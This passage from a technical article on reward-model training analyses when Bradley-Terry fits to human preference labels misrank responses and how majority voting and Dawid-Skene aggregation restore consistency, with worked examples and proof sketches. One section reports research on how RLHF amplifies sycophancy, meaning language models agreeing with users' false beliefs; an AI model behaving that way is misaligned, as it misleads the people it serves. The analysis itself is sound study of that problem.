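| B over C | 70% | 68.65% |
| A over C | 67% | 68.35% |

The fit misses each share by 1.35 percentage points, which is enough to reverse the order of the first pair, where the majority is only one point above half. In general, a fitted reward can put a pair in the wrong order only if its error on that pair is at least as large as the majority's margin over 50%, so when the error is small on every pair, only near-ties can be misordered.

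Ranking by average win rate is an old method called the Borda count. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) treats the average win rate as one possible ranking target and the Bradley-Terry score as another. *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) cites a finding by Gölz and colleagues that direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, also effectively acts as a Borda count. One can defend the average win rate as a better target than the majority's order, but the two targets differ, and a developer who wants one may get the other.

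### When the choice of pairs matters

No increasing link could have produced the shares in that example. If A has a higher reward than B, an increasing link implies that A beats C at least as often as B does, but here A beats C less often. Suppose instead that a strictly increasing link does hold and the loss only assumes the wrong shape for it. If the dataset contains every pair equally often and each response has its own reward, the fit ranks the responses correctly, because a better response wins more often against every opponent and so has a larger summed win rate.

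The fitted reward can rank two responses in the wrong order when pairs are not sampled equally. Suppose four responses have true rewards of 4 for A, 3.8 for B, 1.9 for C and 0 for D, and raters again guess on 20% of comparisons. The dataset contains the pairs A–D, B–C and C–D in equal numbers, and almost no comparisons of A with B. Raters prefer A to D 88.6% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2.05 on the logistic curve. They prefer B to C and C to D 79.6% of the time each, which gives two differences of 1.36, or 2.72 in total between B and D. The fitted reward of B is therefore 0.68 above that of A, although raters prefer A to B 54% of the time.

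Guessing makes a large reward difference look smaller than it is, and it shrinks one large step more than two medium ones. Direct comparisons of A with B counteract this error. If they are half as common as each of the other pairs, the fit still puts B narrowly ahead, but if they are equally common, it puts A narrowly ahead. The result therefore depends on which pairs are collected, as Pukdee and colleagues describe. When each prompt has only one pair of responses, even roughly equal sampling is impossible, and the comparisons constrain each other only through shared features.

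### A fitted direction almost at right angles to the true one

For linear rewards, Cheng and Duchi show in Proposition 4 that, for any convex loss of the usual kind and any direction θ*, there are data for which θ* agrees with the majority everywhere, but every vector that minimizes the expected loss on raw labels makes more errors than θ* and is as close to perpendicular to it as one likes.

Their construction becomes quite intuitive if we give the features names. Let x₁ be the difference in accuracy between two responses and x₂ the difference in formatting. Raters choose response a with probability

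½ + x₁(β|x₂| + 1),

cut off at 0 and 1. The majority always chooses the more accurate response. Formatting never changes which response they favour, but a difference in formatting makes them surer of their choice, and β controls how much. Say β is 120.

Two comparisons make up almost the whole dataset. In the first, response a is more accurate by 1/6 and the formatting is identical, so two thirds of raters choose a. In the second, response b is more accurate by 1/12 and the formatting differs by 1/120. The accuracy gap is half as large, but the formatting difference doubles its effect, so two thirds of raters choose b.

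The logistic loss is smallest when the fitted reward differences are ±log 2, or ±0.693. The comparison with identical formatting sets the weight on accuracy at 0.693 × 6 = 4.16. In the other comparison, accuracy contributes −4.16/12 = −0.347 of the required −0.693, so formatting has to contribute the remaining −0.347. Because the formatting difference is only 1/120, its weight has to be −0.347 × 120 = −41.6. The fitted vector is therefore 84° from the accuracy axis, and a larger β brings the angle closer to 90°.

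The rest of the dataset consists of rare comparisons with Gaussian feature differences. They are included only to make accuracy the unique best direction, and if they are rare enough they hardly move the fit. When the Gaussian differences have equal variances, the share of these pairs that the fitted reward puts in the wrong order is the angle divided by 180°. Here that is 47%, which is little better than chance.

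This result applies directly to linear reward models. Swapping the two responses flips the signs of x₁ and x₂ and replaces the probability with its complement, as it should, so the construction describes a possible set of human comparisons.

It is very contrived, however. Two comparisons have to dominate the data, and the proof requires the Gaussian comparisons to become rarer as the angle approaches 90°. The fitted reward also gets the two dominant comparisons right and matches their shares exactly, so its overall error is only slightly above the best possible. The proposition is about the direction of θ rather than the share of misordered pairs in the dataset. The direction still matters in RLHF because the reward model has to score new responses that the language model produces during training. A test on comparisons like those in the dataset would not reveal the problem, since accuracy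 and calibration would both look nearly perfect.

The mechanism is more plausible than the numbers. It requires a feature that affects how strongly people agree but not which response is better, and a dataset in which that feature correlates with where the logistic curve fits poorly. Readability might be such a feature, if errors are easier to spot in a clearly written answer.

### Rankings that no convex loss on single comparisons can recover

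Proposition 1 in the same paper is about ranking three or more responses to a prompt, and it uses a different standard of correctness from the majority. Give each response one point and divide the point among the responses that beat it, in proportion to how often they did so. A response's score is the number of points it receives, and the task is to order the responses by score. With p_ij as the probability that a random data point records a win of i over j, the score of i is

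Σⱼ p_ij / (Σₗ p_lj).

In the three-response example, A scores 1.119, B 1.109 and C 0.773 by this standard. This ranking happens to agree with the majority and disagree with the Bradley-Terry fit.

Cheng and Duchi prove that the difficulty is general. When each data point is one comparison, no loss that is convex in the scores is consistent for this task. With three responses, suppose A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A. Each response receives one point, so all three tie, no matter how often each pair appears in the data. A tiny change in the win rates can break the tie in favour of any order. The minimizers of a consistent loss must match the order after each such change, so in the limit they must include scores in every order. Averages of a convex loss's minimizers are also minimizers, and a suitable average gives all three responses the same score.

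Equal scores must therefore minimize the loss however often each pair appears. If almost all the data come from the pair in which A beats B, equal scores would have to minimize the loss on that comparison alone. Minimizing the loss would then not guarantee that A scores above B, even in a dataset where A beats B every time, which contradicts consistency.

The proof depends on a perfect cycle, where no reward can agree with every majority. Someone who cares about majorities could also fairly object that the target is only one choice among many, though Cheng and Duchi note that similar negative results hold for more sophisticated versions of the target. The proposition is best read as a limit on what a convex loss can extract from comparisons taken one at a time. Cheng and Duchi also prove that the limit disappears if the loss can use a summary that combines, for each prompt, at least as many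 comparisons as there are responses.

### More than two possible answers

The reassuring result about Gaussian features is for two possible answers, and Proposition 5 shows that it can fail with three or more. Each answer has its own weight vector, apart from one whose score is fixed at zero, and the model turns the scores into probabilities with the multiclass version of the logistic curve. Raters follow this model exactly, except when the scores fall in some very small region, where they choose among the answers at random. Under a technical condition, for any sufficiently small size, some region no larger than that makes the fitted weights differ from the true ones by more than a common scale factor.

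With two answers, the fit could get only the length of a single vector wrong. With three, the fit has two vectors and can get their relative lengths wrong or blend one into the other. Either error can change which answer scores highest. The fitted vectors stay within the plane of the true ones, so they don't pick up irrelevant features as in Proposition 4.

This inconsistency is much milder than it sounds. It arises only if the region is in an unlucky place; Cheng and Duchi construct two candidate regions and show that at least one of them causes the error. The error in the weights also shrinks towards zero as the region does, so a tiny mistake in the link causes only a tiny error in the weights, though more data will not remove it.

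A "tie" option is a natural example in preference data. Suppose the choice between two responses depends on θ·z, while the tendency to call a tie depends on other features, such as the topic of the prompt. A wrong link can change the balance between these two scores, so the model may misjudge when a tie is the most likely answer. It is less likely to misjudge the order of the two responses. If all the features are Gaussian and swapping the responses only swaps the answers "first" and "second", the earlier derivation still applies to θ, so the fitted θ keeps its direction. Proposition 5 is therefore less of a threat to reward models that only have to rank responses than to general classifiers.

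### A counterexample from research on sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, found a related failure while studying why language models agree with users' false beliefs. They divide the responses to a prompt into those that agree with the user's mistake and those that correct it, and compare the two groups' average rewards. They measure the raters' own leaning by taking every pair with one response from each group, converting the share of raters who prefer the agreeing response into log-odds, and averaging the results. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the fitted reward favours agreement exactly when this average is positive.

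They then give an example in which the model is wrong and the signs differ. Responses a and b agree with the user, and c and d correct the user's mistake. The language model produces them with probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which determine how often each pair appears.

| Pair | Share preferring the agreeing response | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| a against c | 41.4% | −0.35 |
| a against d | 12.6% | −1.94 |
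| b against c | 35.6% | −0.59 |
| b against d | 98.0% | +3.89 |

The weighted average of the log-odds is +0.316, so by this measure raters lean towards agreeing responses. But the fitted reward is 0.066 lower on average for those responses.

The first-order condition explains the reversal. Adding the conditions for a and b cancels the comparison between them, so the fitted probabilities for the four mixed pairs must match the observed shares on average. That average is 48.4%, slightly in favour of correction. The average log-odds are positive almost entirely because of one pair, in which 98% of raters prefer b to d. Log-odds grow without limit as a share approaches 100%, so one extreme pair can dominate their average but has much less influence on an average of win rates. The Bradley-Terry fit follows the win rates, as in the three-response example.

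Here the wrong loss makes the reward less sycophantic than the log-odds would suggest, so the example doesn't show that misspecification causes sycophancy. The misspecification is also large. Raters prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% and c to b 64%, which forms a cycle, but the fitted rewards give b only about a 58% chance of beating d.

Shapira and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently small misfit cannot reverse the sign. Let ε be the average gap between the true and fitted probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose all these probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then the fitted reward gap is at least the average log-odds minus

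ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

If the probabilities stay between 20% and 80% and the fit misses by 2 points on average, any leaning above 0.125 in log-odds keeps its sign. In the counterexample, the probabilities range from 2% to 98% (δ = 0.02) and the average miss is about 17 points, so the bound guarantees the sign only for leanings above almost 9. The bound is most useful when raters are divided and the model fits well, and is very weak when some pairs are nearly unanimous.

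### Guarantees that don't assume a link

Mohri and Zhong look for guarantees that hold whatever the raters' choice probabilities are. They begin with a negative result about models that, like neural networks, give nearly equal scores to nearly identical responses. For example, a dataset might contain a single comparison of two such responses, on which raters are unanimous. If every reward model in the class scores the two responses within 0.01 of each other, a model that gives both a score of zero has a loss within 0.005 of the lowest in the class. But it has not learned which response is better, and if ties are broken against it, its ranking error is 100%. So a loss close to the minimum doesn't guarantee any limit below 100% on ranking error that holds for every possible dataset.

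This problem is different from a wrong link. The labels in the example are perfect, so collecting more or taking a vote would not help. The result doesn't imply that the exact minimizer ranks the responses wrongly.

Mohri and Zhong's positive results require a margin. Suppose that every reward model under consideration keeps the two scores in a pair at least γ apart, and that the class contains models that achieve this gap exactly in either direction. With the Bradley-Terry loss,

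excess ranking error ≤ (excess loss) / γ,

where both excesses are relative to the best that the class could do on each comparison separately. No assumption about the link appears anywhere.

The way the theorem measures excess loss gives even the best fit a positive excess when one reward function can't match all the choice probabilities at once. In the three-response example, this excess is about 0.0004. With a margin of 0.01, the theorem allows up to 4 percentage points of additional ranking error, and the actual figure is 0.67 points, from misordering A and B. The guarantee therefore limits the ranking error that a wrong loss can add but doesn't rule it out. Mohri and Zhong also point out that a fixed margin is often impossible, because if a continuous model prefers one response for some prompts and the other for different prompts, its score difference must be zero somewhere in between.

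They therefore move the margin into the loss by subtracting γ from the reward difference first. Even a correctly ranked pair now incurs a substantial loss unless the preferred response has a much higher reward. Their theorem for this loss holds for ordinary neural networks, but its bound on the excess ranking error has an extra term for the difficulty of satisfying the margin.

This term is large when preferences are noisy. A short convexity argument shows that it is at least the average share of raters in the minority. If every comparison splits 60 to 40, the term is at least 0.40, but putting every pair in the wrong order would increase the error by only 0.20, from 40% to 60%, so the bound is true but rules nothing out. When all comparisons split in the same proportion, the bound can be informative only if more than two thirds of raters agree on each one.

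The guarantee is strongest when raters never disagree. Mohri and Zhong prove that if a finite dataset has unanimous labels and some model in the class can order every pair correctly, then driving the logistic loss to zero puts every pair in the right order. Individual raters' answers seldom meet these conditions, but majority labels can come close when some reward agrees with every majority.

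## What majority voting restores

A fit to raw labels goes wrong when no reward can match the share of raters preferring each response across all comparisons at once. Pukdee and colleagues' result holds for any set of labels, so with majority labels the fit comes as close as it can to the probability that most of a panel of m raters prefers response a. As m grows, this probability approaches 1 wherever most of the population prefers a, and 0 wherever most prefer b. The link function affects how fast this happens, but not the limit. A reward that agrees with every majority can match these extreme probabilities if scaled up enough, because the logistic curve is close to 0 or 1 at large reward differences.

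### Three, five and seven votes

In the three-response example, 51% of raters prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 67% prefer A to C. The fit to raw labels put B first, against the majority. Suppose now that each time a pair appears in the data, a new panel of m raters votes on it and the dataset keeps only the winner. With three votes, a response that a share p of raters prefers wins if two or three of them choose it, which has probability

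3p²(1 − p) + p³.

For B against C this is 3 × 0.49 × 0.3 + 0.343 = 0.784. For a larger odd panel of m raters, the probability is the sum of C(m, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ᵐ⁻ᵏ over every k above m/2, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the m raters.

The fitted rewards still follow the order of the summed win rates, but the win rates are now those of the majority labels.

| Votes per pair | A over B | B over C | A over C | A's total | B's total |
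|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0% | 70.0% | 67.0% | 1.180 | 1.190 |
| 3 | 51.5% | 78.4% | 74.5% | 1.260 | 1.269 |
| 5 | 51.9% | 83.7% | 79.5% | 1.314 | 1.318 |
| 7 | 52.2% | 87.4% | 83.2% | 1.354 | 1.352 |
| 9 | 52.5% | 90.1% | 86.0% | 1.385 | 1.377 |
| 101 | 58.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.58 | 1.42 |

B stays ahead with three or five votes, and A moves ahead with seven. A comes first once its lead over B in direct comparisons exceeds B's advantage in comparisons with C. With one vote, the lead is 2 points and the advantage is 3. With five votes they are 3.7 and 4.2, and with seven, 4.4 and 4.2. Adding votes increases both numbers at first, but B's advantage eventually disappears because, with enough votes, A and B both beat C almost every time.

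Seven votes are only just enough to rank A above B, as the fitted reward of A is then only about 0.002 higher. The label on that pair is still close to a coin toss, and it would take about 6,800 votes for it to favour A 95% of the time. The ranking recovers with far fewer votes because it depends on averages over many panels.

With unlimited votes, each response's total is the number of opponents it beats by majority. Ranking by this total is a voting method called Copeland's rule, so as votes increase, majority labels move the fit from a Borda ranking to a Copeland ranking. If the majority preferences have no cycles, the Copeland ranking agrees with the majority on every pair.

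Adding one more vote to an odd-sized panel does not improve the majority label if ties are broken by a coin toss. The label favours A exactly as often with four votes as with three, and two votes do no better than a single rater. A fixed tie-breaking rule can be worse than a coin toss, because it can systematically favour one position. *Whose Gold?* (2026) describes data with two annotators in each pool, where the two experts on an item disagreed 50.1% of the time, so the tie-breaking rule decided about half of the "majority" labels.

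### Why the shape of the link drops out

Cheng and Duchi prove the general version of this result as Theorem 2. In terms of reward models, let rₘ be the reward in some class that minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss on majority labels from m votes, with unlimited comparisons. As m goes to infinity, the ranking error of rₘ approaches the lowest error that any function could achieve. The theorem has three main conditions:

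- Some reward in the class agrees with the majority on every comparison (optimal predictability).
- Multiplying a reward in the class by any positive number gives another reward in the class.
- Exact 50–50 splits have probability zero.

The class doesn't have to be linear or convex, so the theorem applies directly to neural reward models whose output can be scaled freely. It also covers other losses, provided they are consistent when any function is allowed and fall to zero as the gap between the correct answer's score and the others grows.

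To prove this for the Bradley-Terry loss, let r* be a reward that agrees with every majority, and multiply it by a large number t. The loss on a correctly labeled comparison is then log(1 + exp(−t|Δ*|)), where Δ* is the reward difference under r*, and a large enough t makes this as small as we like. For any fixed t, the labels become right almost everywhere as m grows, so the lowest achievable loss goes to zero.

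A reward that misorders a pair, on the other hand, incurs a loss of at least log 2, or 0.69, whenever the label on that pair is right. So

share of pairs misordered ≤ (loss / log 2) + (share of labels that are wrong).

Both terms go to zero for the fitted reward, and the link affects only how quickly the labels become correct. The argument gives no general rate, because pairs that r* barely separates need a large t and pairs on which raters are almost evenly divided need a large m.

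In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) suggest thinking of rater disagreement as a limit on the length of θ, because when raters disagree, the loss penalizes large reward differences in either direction. Minimizing the loss within this limit can mean getting some small differences wrong. Majority voting removes the disagreement and therefore the limit.

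Their work also shows why the theorem needs rewards that can be scaled up. For example, suppose a single rater never errs and has a reward that gives the second of two features twice the weight of the first. The responses a, b and c have features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1), so the rater ranks them a, c, b. If the developer restricts θ to length 1, the Bradley-Terry fit points only about 3° away from the first feature. It ranks b above c because the two comparisons with a involve much larger differences and dominate the loss. Voting would not help, because the labels are already perfect. Penalizing large weights, as is common in machine learning, can have the same effect, and Theorem 2 does not cover it.

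Exact ties cause a related problem. Their majority label is equally likely to go either way however many people vote, so they always penalize large reward differences. If ties make up a fixed share of the data, the loss can't go to zero, and its shape still matters. Near-ties have the same effect until m is large enough to settle them.

### Two tests of the theorem

For linear rewards, the direction of θ also converges to the true direction θ* (Corollary 4.1 in the same paper), provided the comparisons are varied enough that no other direction ranks them all correctly. This reverses the negative result, in which the fitted vector is almost at right angles to the true one, but only in the limit.

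In the example with accuracy and formatting, two thirds of raters chose the more accurate response in each of the two dominant comparisons. A majority vote of five raters chooses it 79% of the time. The required reward differences both increase from 0.69 to 1.33, so both weights grow by the same factor. If the other comparisons are rare enough to ignore, the fitted vector nearly doubles in length but stays 84° from the accuracy axis.

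Those rare comparisons eventually fix the direction. Once the labels on the two dominant comparisons are almost noiseless, any long vector that orders both correctly fits them almost perfectly, including one along the accuracy axis. The remaining loss then comes mainly from the rare comparisons, and only the accuracy axis orders all of those correctly. The rarer they are, the more votes this takes.

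The theorem's guarantee also covers only the kinds of comparisons that appear in the data. Suppose raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with rewards of 3.8 for A, 4 for B, 2 for C and 0 for D, and the dataset contains only the pairs A–D, B–C and C–D. A fit to the raw labels recovers all four rewards, up to a constant. If each label is instead the majority vote of three raters, A beats D 99.86% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 6.56. B beats C and C beats D 96.1% of the time each, which corresponds to a difference of 3.20 per pair and puts B 6.40 above D. The fit now ranks A above B, although 55% of raters prefer B.

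Voting created the error here, because the majority of several logistic choices doesn't follow a logistic curve. A small panel therefore makes a correctly specified loss misspecified. Five votes widen the gap from 0.16 to 0.70. Theorem 2 still holds, because A and B never appear together and their order doesn't count towards the error. In RLHF, their order would count because the reward model also scores new responses.

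Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) support the same contrast between raw and majority labels in their research on voting rules, *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. They study fitting one linear reward to voters who each rank the responses by their own linear reward. They prove that a reward fitted to individual preferences with the Bradley-Terry loss can contradict the majority's order, even when some linear reward could reproduce that order and every pair appears equally often. Fitting to the majority's preference on each pair instead removes this failure.

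A larger reward model cannot reliably replace majority voting. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure persists for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree. Their construction has two groups of voters, and the larger group casts two thirds of the votes and has a linear ranking. The majority on every pair therefore agrees with a reward already in the class, but fitting to the raw labels still does not recover it. Theorem 2 applies here, so majority voting with enough votes per pair would recover the larger group's ranking.

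### Any link that keeps the order

Theorem 3 concerns linear models with Gaussian features and any number of possible answers, whose true weight vectors together form a matrix Θ*. The only assumption about the link is that the answer with the highest score is also the one that raters choose most often. If Θₘ is the fit to majority labels with the logistic loss, then

‖Θₘ‖ → ∞ and Θₘ / ‖Θₘ‖ → Θ* / ‖Θ*‖ as m → ∞.

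As m increases, the relative sizes and directions of the fitted weights become correct, and their overall length grows without limit. For every m, the fitted vectors stay in the plane of the true ones, as they do with raw labels.

Theorem 3 matters when raters have a third option, such as calling a tie. With only two possible answers, it corrects no error. Under Gaussian features, the direction is already correct at m = 1, and the same derivation works for any m because the chance of winning a majority vote depends only on the true reward difference.

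Cheng and Duchi illustrate this case with a simulation that has three answers and two features. The true weight vectors are (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the third score is fixed at zero. Simulated raters follow the multiclass logistic curve when the length of the score vector is at most 3. For longer vectors, the simulation multiplies the scores by 0.1, which makes the raters' choices more random where the best answer should be most obvious. If the features are standard Gaussian, this scaling affects about 7% of inputs.

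They ran the simulation with m = 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 votes on each of 10,000 inputs, repeating it 100 times for each m, and report that the error in the normalized weights falls towards zero as m grows. Only m = 1 and m = 4 are close to the panel sizes in preference datasets. Because the raters are hesitant, it takes many votes for the majority to pick the best answer reliably. When the scores are 0, 4 and 0, for example, the best answer gets 43% of the votes and each of the others gets 29%, so a panel of four often picks the wrong one. The total number of labels also rises from 10,000 to more than 10 million, and the simulation doesn't test whether it would have been better to use the extra labels on new inputs.

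### A repair with finitely many labels

Every convex loss on single comparisons failed on the points ranking, in which each response divides one point among the responses that beat it. Proposition 2 gives a more practical solution that requires only a fixed number of labels per prompt. For this result only, m is the number of comparisons collected for each prompt, with the pair chosen at random each time, and k is the number of responses.

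The procedure does not use a majority vote. For each prompt, let mᵢⱼ be the number of times i beat j, and mⱼ the number of times j lost. The developer gives response i the observed score

mᵢ₁/m₁ + mᵢ₂/m₂ + … + mᵢₖ/mₖ,

and trains a model to predict these scores with squared error. If some response never lost, one of the denominators is zero, and the developer drops the prompt.

This works because, among the comparisons that j lost, the expected share won by i is exactly the share in the population. The observed scores for one prompt may be very noisy, but they are right on average, and squared error is smallest at the average. The procedure is consistent whenever m is at least k, the smallest number of comparisons in which every response can lose once. It even works when the majorities form a cycle, since the points are well defined there too. (The argument does require every response to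 lose sometimes. If one response always wins, the procedure drops the prompt every time.)

At m = k, the procedure is consistent but inefficient. In the three-response example, three random comparisons have only a 20% chance of including one loss for each response, so the developer would discard four fifths of the data. With ten responses and ten comparisons, the developer would keep at most about one prompt in 2,800. The share kept rises quickly with more comparisons per prompt.

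Developers would also have to change their data collection and their loss. Many datasets have only one pair of responses per prompt, which leaves nothing to combine. The target is the points ranking, which may differ from the majority's order, so Proposition 2 doesn't guarantee agreement with the majority.

### How many votes the general bound needs

Theorem 1 tries to say what a finite number of votes achieves when the model can be any function. It gives a straight-line relationship between the loss and the error one cares about. With C as the extra loss that a wrong answer is certain to cost when the label is right,

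excess error ≤ (16 / C) × excess loss,

for every model whose excess error is above some floor. The floor shrinks as m grows. The theorem even holds for some losses that are inconsistent on raw labels, which makes it valuable for complicated prediction problems. For two answers, the Bradley-Terry loss is already consistent when any function is allowed, so the theorem can only strengthen a guarantee that exists without voting.

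Cheng and Duchi work out the numbers for the truncated quadratic loss, which is (1 − u)² when the margin u is below 1 and zero otherwise. Here u is the reward difference in favour of the labelled winner. With raw labels, the square of the excess error is at most the excess loss, so to guarantee an excess error below 0.1 one needs an excess loss below 0.01. With majority labels, and no assumption about how divided raters are, the bound is

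(1/16) × (excess error − √(32 log 40 / m)) ≤ excess loss.

Since 32 log 40 is about 118 and an error can't exceed 1, the bound is uninformative until m exceeds about 118. The bound for majority labels is never the stronger of the two when m is below about 484,000. Their plot accordingly uses values of m from 65,536 to 4.3 billion, and they describe these bounds as generally conservative. For the Bradley-Terry loss, the same formula gives a threshold of about 114.

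The number of votes needed is still impractical when raters are less divided. If every comparison splits at least 70 to 30, the floor disappears entirely once m is large enough, but for the Bradley-Terry loss this takes more than 700 votes per comparison.

These numbers reflect the method of proof more than how votes behave. The proof bounds the chance of a wrong majority label by 4 exp(−mD²/2), where m is the number of votes and D is the gap between the majority's and minority's shares. For a 70–30 split and five votes, the actual chance is 0.16, but the bound is 2.68, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

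Majority voting with a small panel can make the loss more sensitive to misordered pairs. If every comparison splits 70 to 30, putting a pair in the wrong order adds at least 0.08 to the loss on that pair with raw labels, relative to the best possible prediction. With majorities of five, it adds at least 0.25, about three times as much. This does not guarantee a correct ranking when the reward class is restricted, because the best reward in the class may still have a substantial excess loss.

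Another way to get a large m is to pool answers from similar examples. In an appendix, Cheng and Duchi replace the panel with the K nearest neighbours of each example and take the majority of their labels. They prove that this method is consistent if K grows with the dataset but shrinks to zero as a fraction of it. They caution that this is essentially a known result about nearest-neighbour methods. For preferences, the method would count raters' answers about other prompts as extra votes, which makes sense only if a dataset has many comparisons with nearly the same features.

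### When no reward agrees with every majority

Optimal predictability is the theorem's most demanding condition. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, when each response can have any reward and no vote is tied, a reward that matches every majority exists if and only if the majorities contain no cycle.

Suppose 40% of raters rank three responses A, B, C; 35% rank them B, C, A; 20% rank them C, A, B; and 5% rank them B, A, C. Then 60% prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C, and 55% prefer C to A. These majorities form a cycle. The best available ranking is A, B, C, because it goes against only the narrowest majority.

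If all pairs appear equally often, the fit to raw labels ranks the responses B, A, C, which contradicts two majorities. With 101 votes per pair, the totals are 1.14 for A, 1.02 for B and 0.84 for C, so the fit produces the best ranking, A, B, C. Adding more votes then makes the fit worse, because as every majority becomes certain, each response beats exactly one other and all three totals approach 1. With 1,001 votes, the fitted rewards are within about 0.002 of one another, although 80% of raters prefer B to C. The raw labels show that this majority is much larger than the other two, but with enough votes per pair, the aggregated labels no longer do.

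A restricted reward class can fail without any cycle. Ge and colleagues give an example in which every voter has a linear reward and the majority's order is coherent, but no linear reward reproduces it. A simpler case has three equal groups of raters, who care only about accuracy, clarity and brevity, respectively. There are four prompts, each with one pair of responses:

| Prompt | Accuracy of a minus b | Clarity of a minus b | Brevity of a minus b | Share preferring a |
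|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | −4 | 2/3 |
| 2 | +1 | −4 | +1 | 2/3 |
| 3 | −4 | +1 | +1 | 2/3 |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | +1 | all |

A majority prefers a on every prompt. But the first three rows add up to −2 in every column, so a linear reward that favours a on all three prompts must give the three qualities a negative total weight. It would then favour b on the fourth prompt, where b is worse on every quality.

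If the four prompts are equally common, the fit to raw labels gives each quality a weight of about 0.10. It orders the fourth pair correctly but goes against the majority on the other three. The fit to noiseless majority labels gives each quality a weight of about −0.30, so it penalizes accuracy, clarity and brevity. It agrees with the majority on the first three pairs, but in the fourth it scores the response that everyone prefers 0.90 lower than the other.

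The failure on the fourth prompt is an instance of a general result. Ge and colleagues prove that any rule that produces a linear ranking from majority preferences alone must sometimes rank a pair against every voter's preference. Hard majority labels leave out the margin, so when the reward class forces a compromise, the fit gives unanimous preferences no more weight than narrow majorities. Ge and colleagues propose a rule, based on Copeland's, that respects unanimous preferences and also reproduces the majority's order whenever a linear reward can. It works directly on the voters' rankings, so a developer could not implement it just by changing the labels and keeping the Bradley-Terry loss.

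## Whether the guarantee extends to Dawid–Skene labels

Theorem 2 covers a plain majority vote among raters drawn independently from one population. Dawid–Skene gives raters unequal weights that depend on their answers to other comparisons. Cheng and Duchi don't prove the theorem for such labels, and Cheng and colleagues leave open how much methods more sophisticated than majority voting would help. But the proof of Theorem 2 assumes little about the vote, so a short argument extends the theorem to Dawid–Skene labels under a condition that only some groups of raters meet.

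### What the proof needs from the labels

The proof, in Appendix D.2 of Cheng and Duchi's paper, uses the majority vote in two steps. The first requires that, for almost every comparison, one label becomes clearly more probable than the other as m grows. The second requires that, for a fixed reward that agrees with every majority, the loss approaches the loss on noiseless labels. Both hold because the majority label equals the population's preference with probability tending to one. Any other consensus label with this property would also work, provided that reward differences aren't so large that a few wrong labels dominate the loss.

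For the Bradley-Terry loss, we can reuse the earlier bound, in which the share of misordered pairs is at most the loss divided by log 2, plus the share of wrong labels. Call the share of wrong labels ε, and again multiply a reward r* that agrees with every majority by a number t. If the reward differences Δ* under r* never exceed B in size, wrong labels add at most tBε to the average loss. The fitted reward's loss is no higher than that of the scaled-up r*, so for every t,

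share of pairs misordered ≤ (E[log(1 + exp(−t|Δ*|))] + tBε) / log 2 + ε.

If ε goes to zero, we can let t grow slowly enough that the right-hand side also goes to zero. The argument works regardless of how the labels were produced, and it allows errors on different comparisons to be related.

The guarantee holds only if the label errors disappear as m grows, so a small but constant error rate is not enough. If all the reward differences under r* lie between 1 and 4, the bound allows up to 25% of pairs to be misordered when 1% of labels are wrong, and up to 4% when 0.1% are wrong. The actual share of misordered pairs may be much smaller.

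Cheng and Duchi already use some of this freedom. One of their lemmas concerns the loss that a wrong answer must add when the model can be any function, and it holds for any aggregation method. Their nearest-neighbour result relies on this lemma, so using answers from other examples does not in principle prevent a guarantee.

### When every rater leans the right way

Suppose that on some comparison, each rater independently picks the majority's preferred response with probability at least ½ + η, for some positive η. The model in Cheng and colleagues' paper has this feature, since its raters share one θ* and each rater's link always favours the better response. In the one-coin version of Dawid–Skene, the hard label is the sign of Σⱼ wⱼYᵢⱼ. If every weight is positive, every rater pulls this sum in the right direction on average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sum of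 independent terms strays from its average, then gives

P(wrong label) ≤ exp(−2η² m_eff), where m_eff = (Σⱼ wⱼ)² / Σⱼ wⱼ².

The quantity m_eff is an effective number of raters. It equals m when all weights are equal and falls towards 1 when one rater dominates. If the weights stay between two fixed positive numbers, m_eff grows in proportion to m, and the probability of a wrong label goes to zero.

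The part of this argument about the weights doesn't use the raters' true accuracies, so it holds even if the estimated accuracies are wrong and Dawid–Skene ranks the best rater last. Suppose a developer limits the estimates to between 55% and 95%. The largest weight is then at most about 15 times the smallest, and m_eff is at least 24% of m for any combination of weights in that range. The worst combination therefore has the same guarantee as a plain majority vote among about a quarter as many raters.

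This is an argument rather than a published theorem, and it relies on a few assumptions about the weights. They have to be bounded because EM can estimate a rater's accuracy at 100%, which gives that rater an infinite weight. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Majority Voting* that when the answers of several AI models are combined, a vote with the correct log-odds weights is more accurate than any single model, unless one model's weight is at least as large as all the others' together. In that case the vote copies that model, as in the earlier example of one strong rater and two weak ones.

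Copying one rater is sensible if the estimates are right, but it can add many labeling errors if they are wrong. If five raters are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is wrong on 16% of comparisons, while a weighted vote that mistakenly gives one of them more weight than the other four combined is wrong on 30%.

The weights also have to be independent of the votes they multiply. Dawid–Skene estimates them from the same answers, so a rater's vote on a comparison slightly affects that rater's weight. If the group of raters is fixed, this effect disappears as the number of comparisons grows without limit. In a small dataset, a developer can avoid it by estimating the weights from other comparisons.

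A subtler assumption is that a rater's two possible answers carry the same weight, which may not hold with full confusion matrices. The rater in the earlier example is 95% accurate when the first response is better and 75% accurate when the second is. An answer of "first" adds 1.34 to the evidence for the first response, while an answer of "second" adds 2.71 to the evidence for the second. If all raters have these estimates and 60% of them choose the first response, the second is still labeled better, however many raters there are.

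That correction may be right if the raters favour whichever response comes first. But if the gap between 95% and 75% is only estimation error, the label contradicts the majority without good reason. The one-coin version is safer for raters who ignore position.

If all raters get the same weight, Dawid–Skene's hard label is the majority label, and Theorem 2 applies as it stands.

### A bloc of raters who prefer longer responses

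The argument still holds when some raters lean the wrong way on a comparison, as long as the weighted average of the raters' leanings favours the same response as the plain average. A bias that many raters share can break this condition, because Dawid–Skene estimates raters' accuracy from their agreement with one another.

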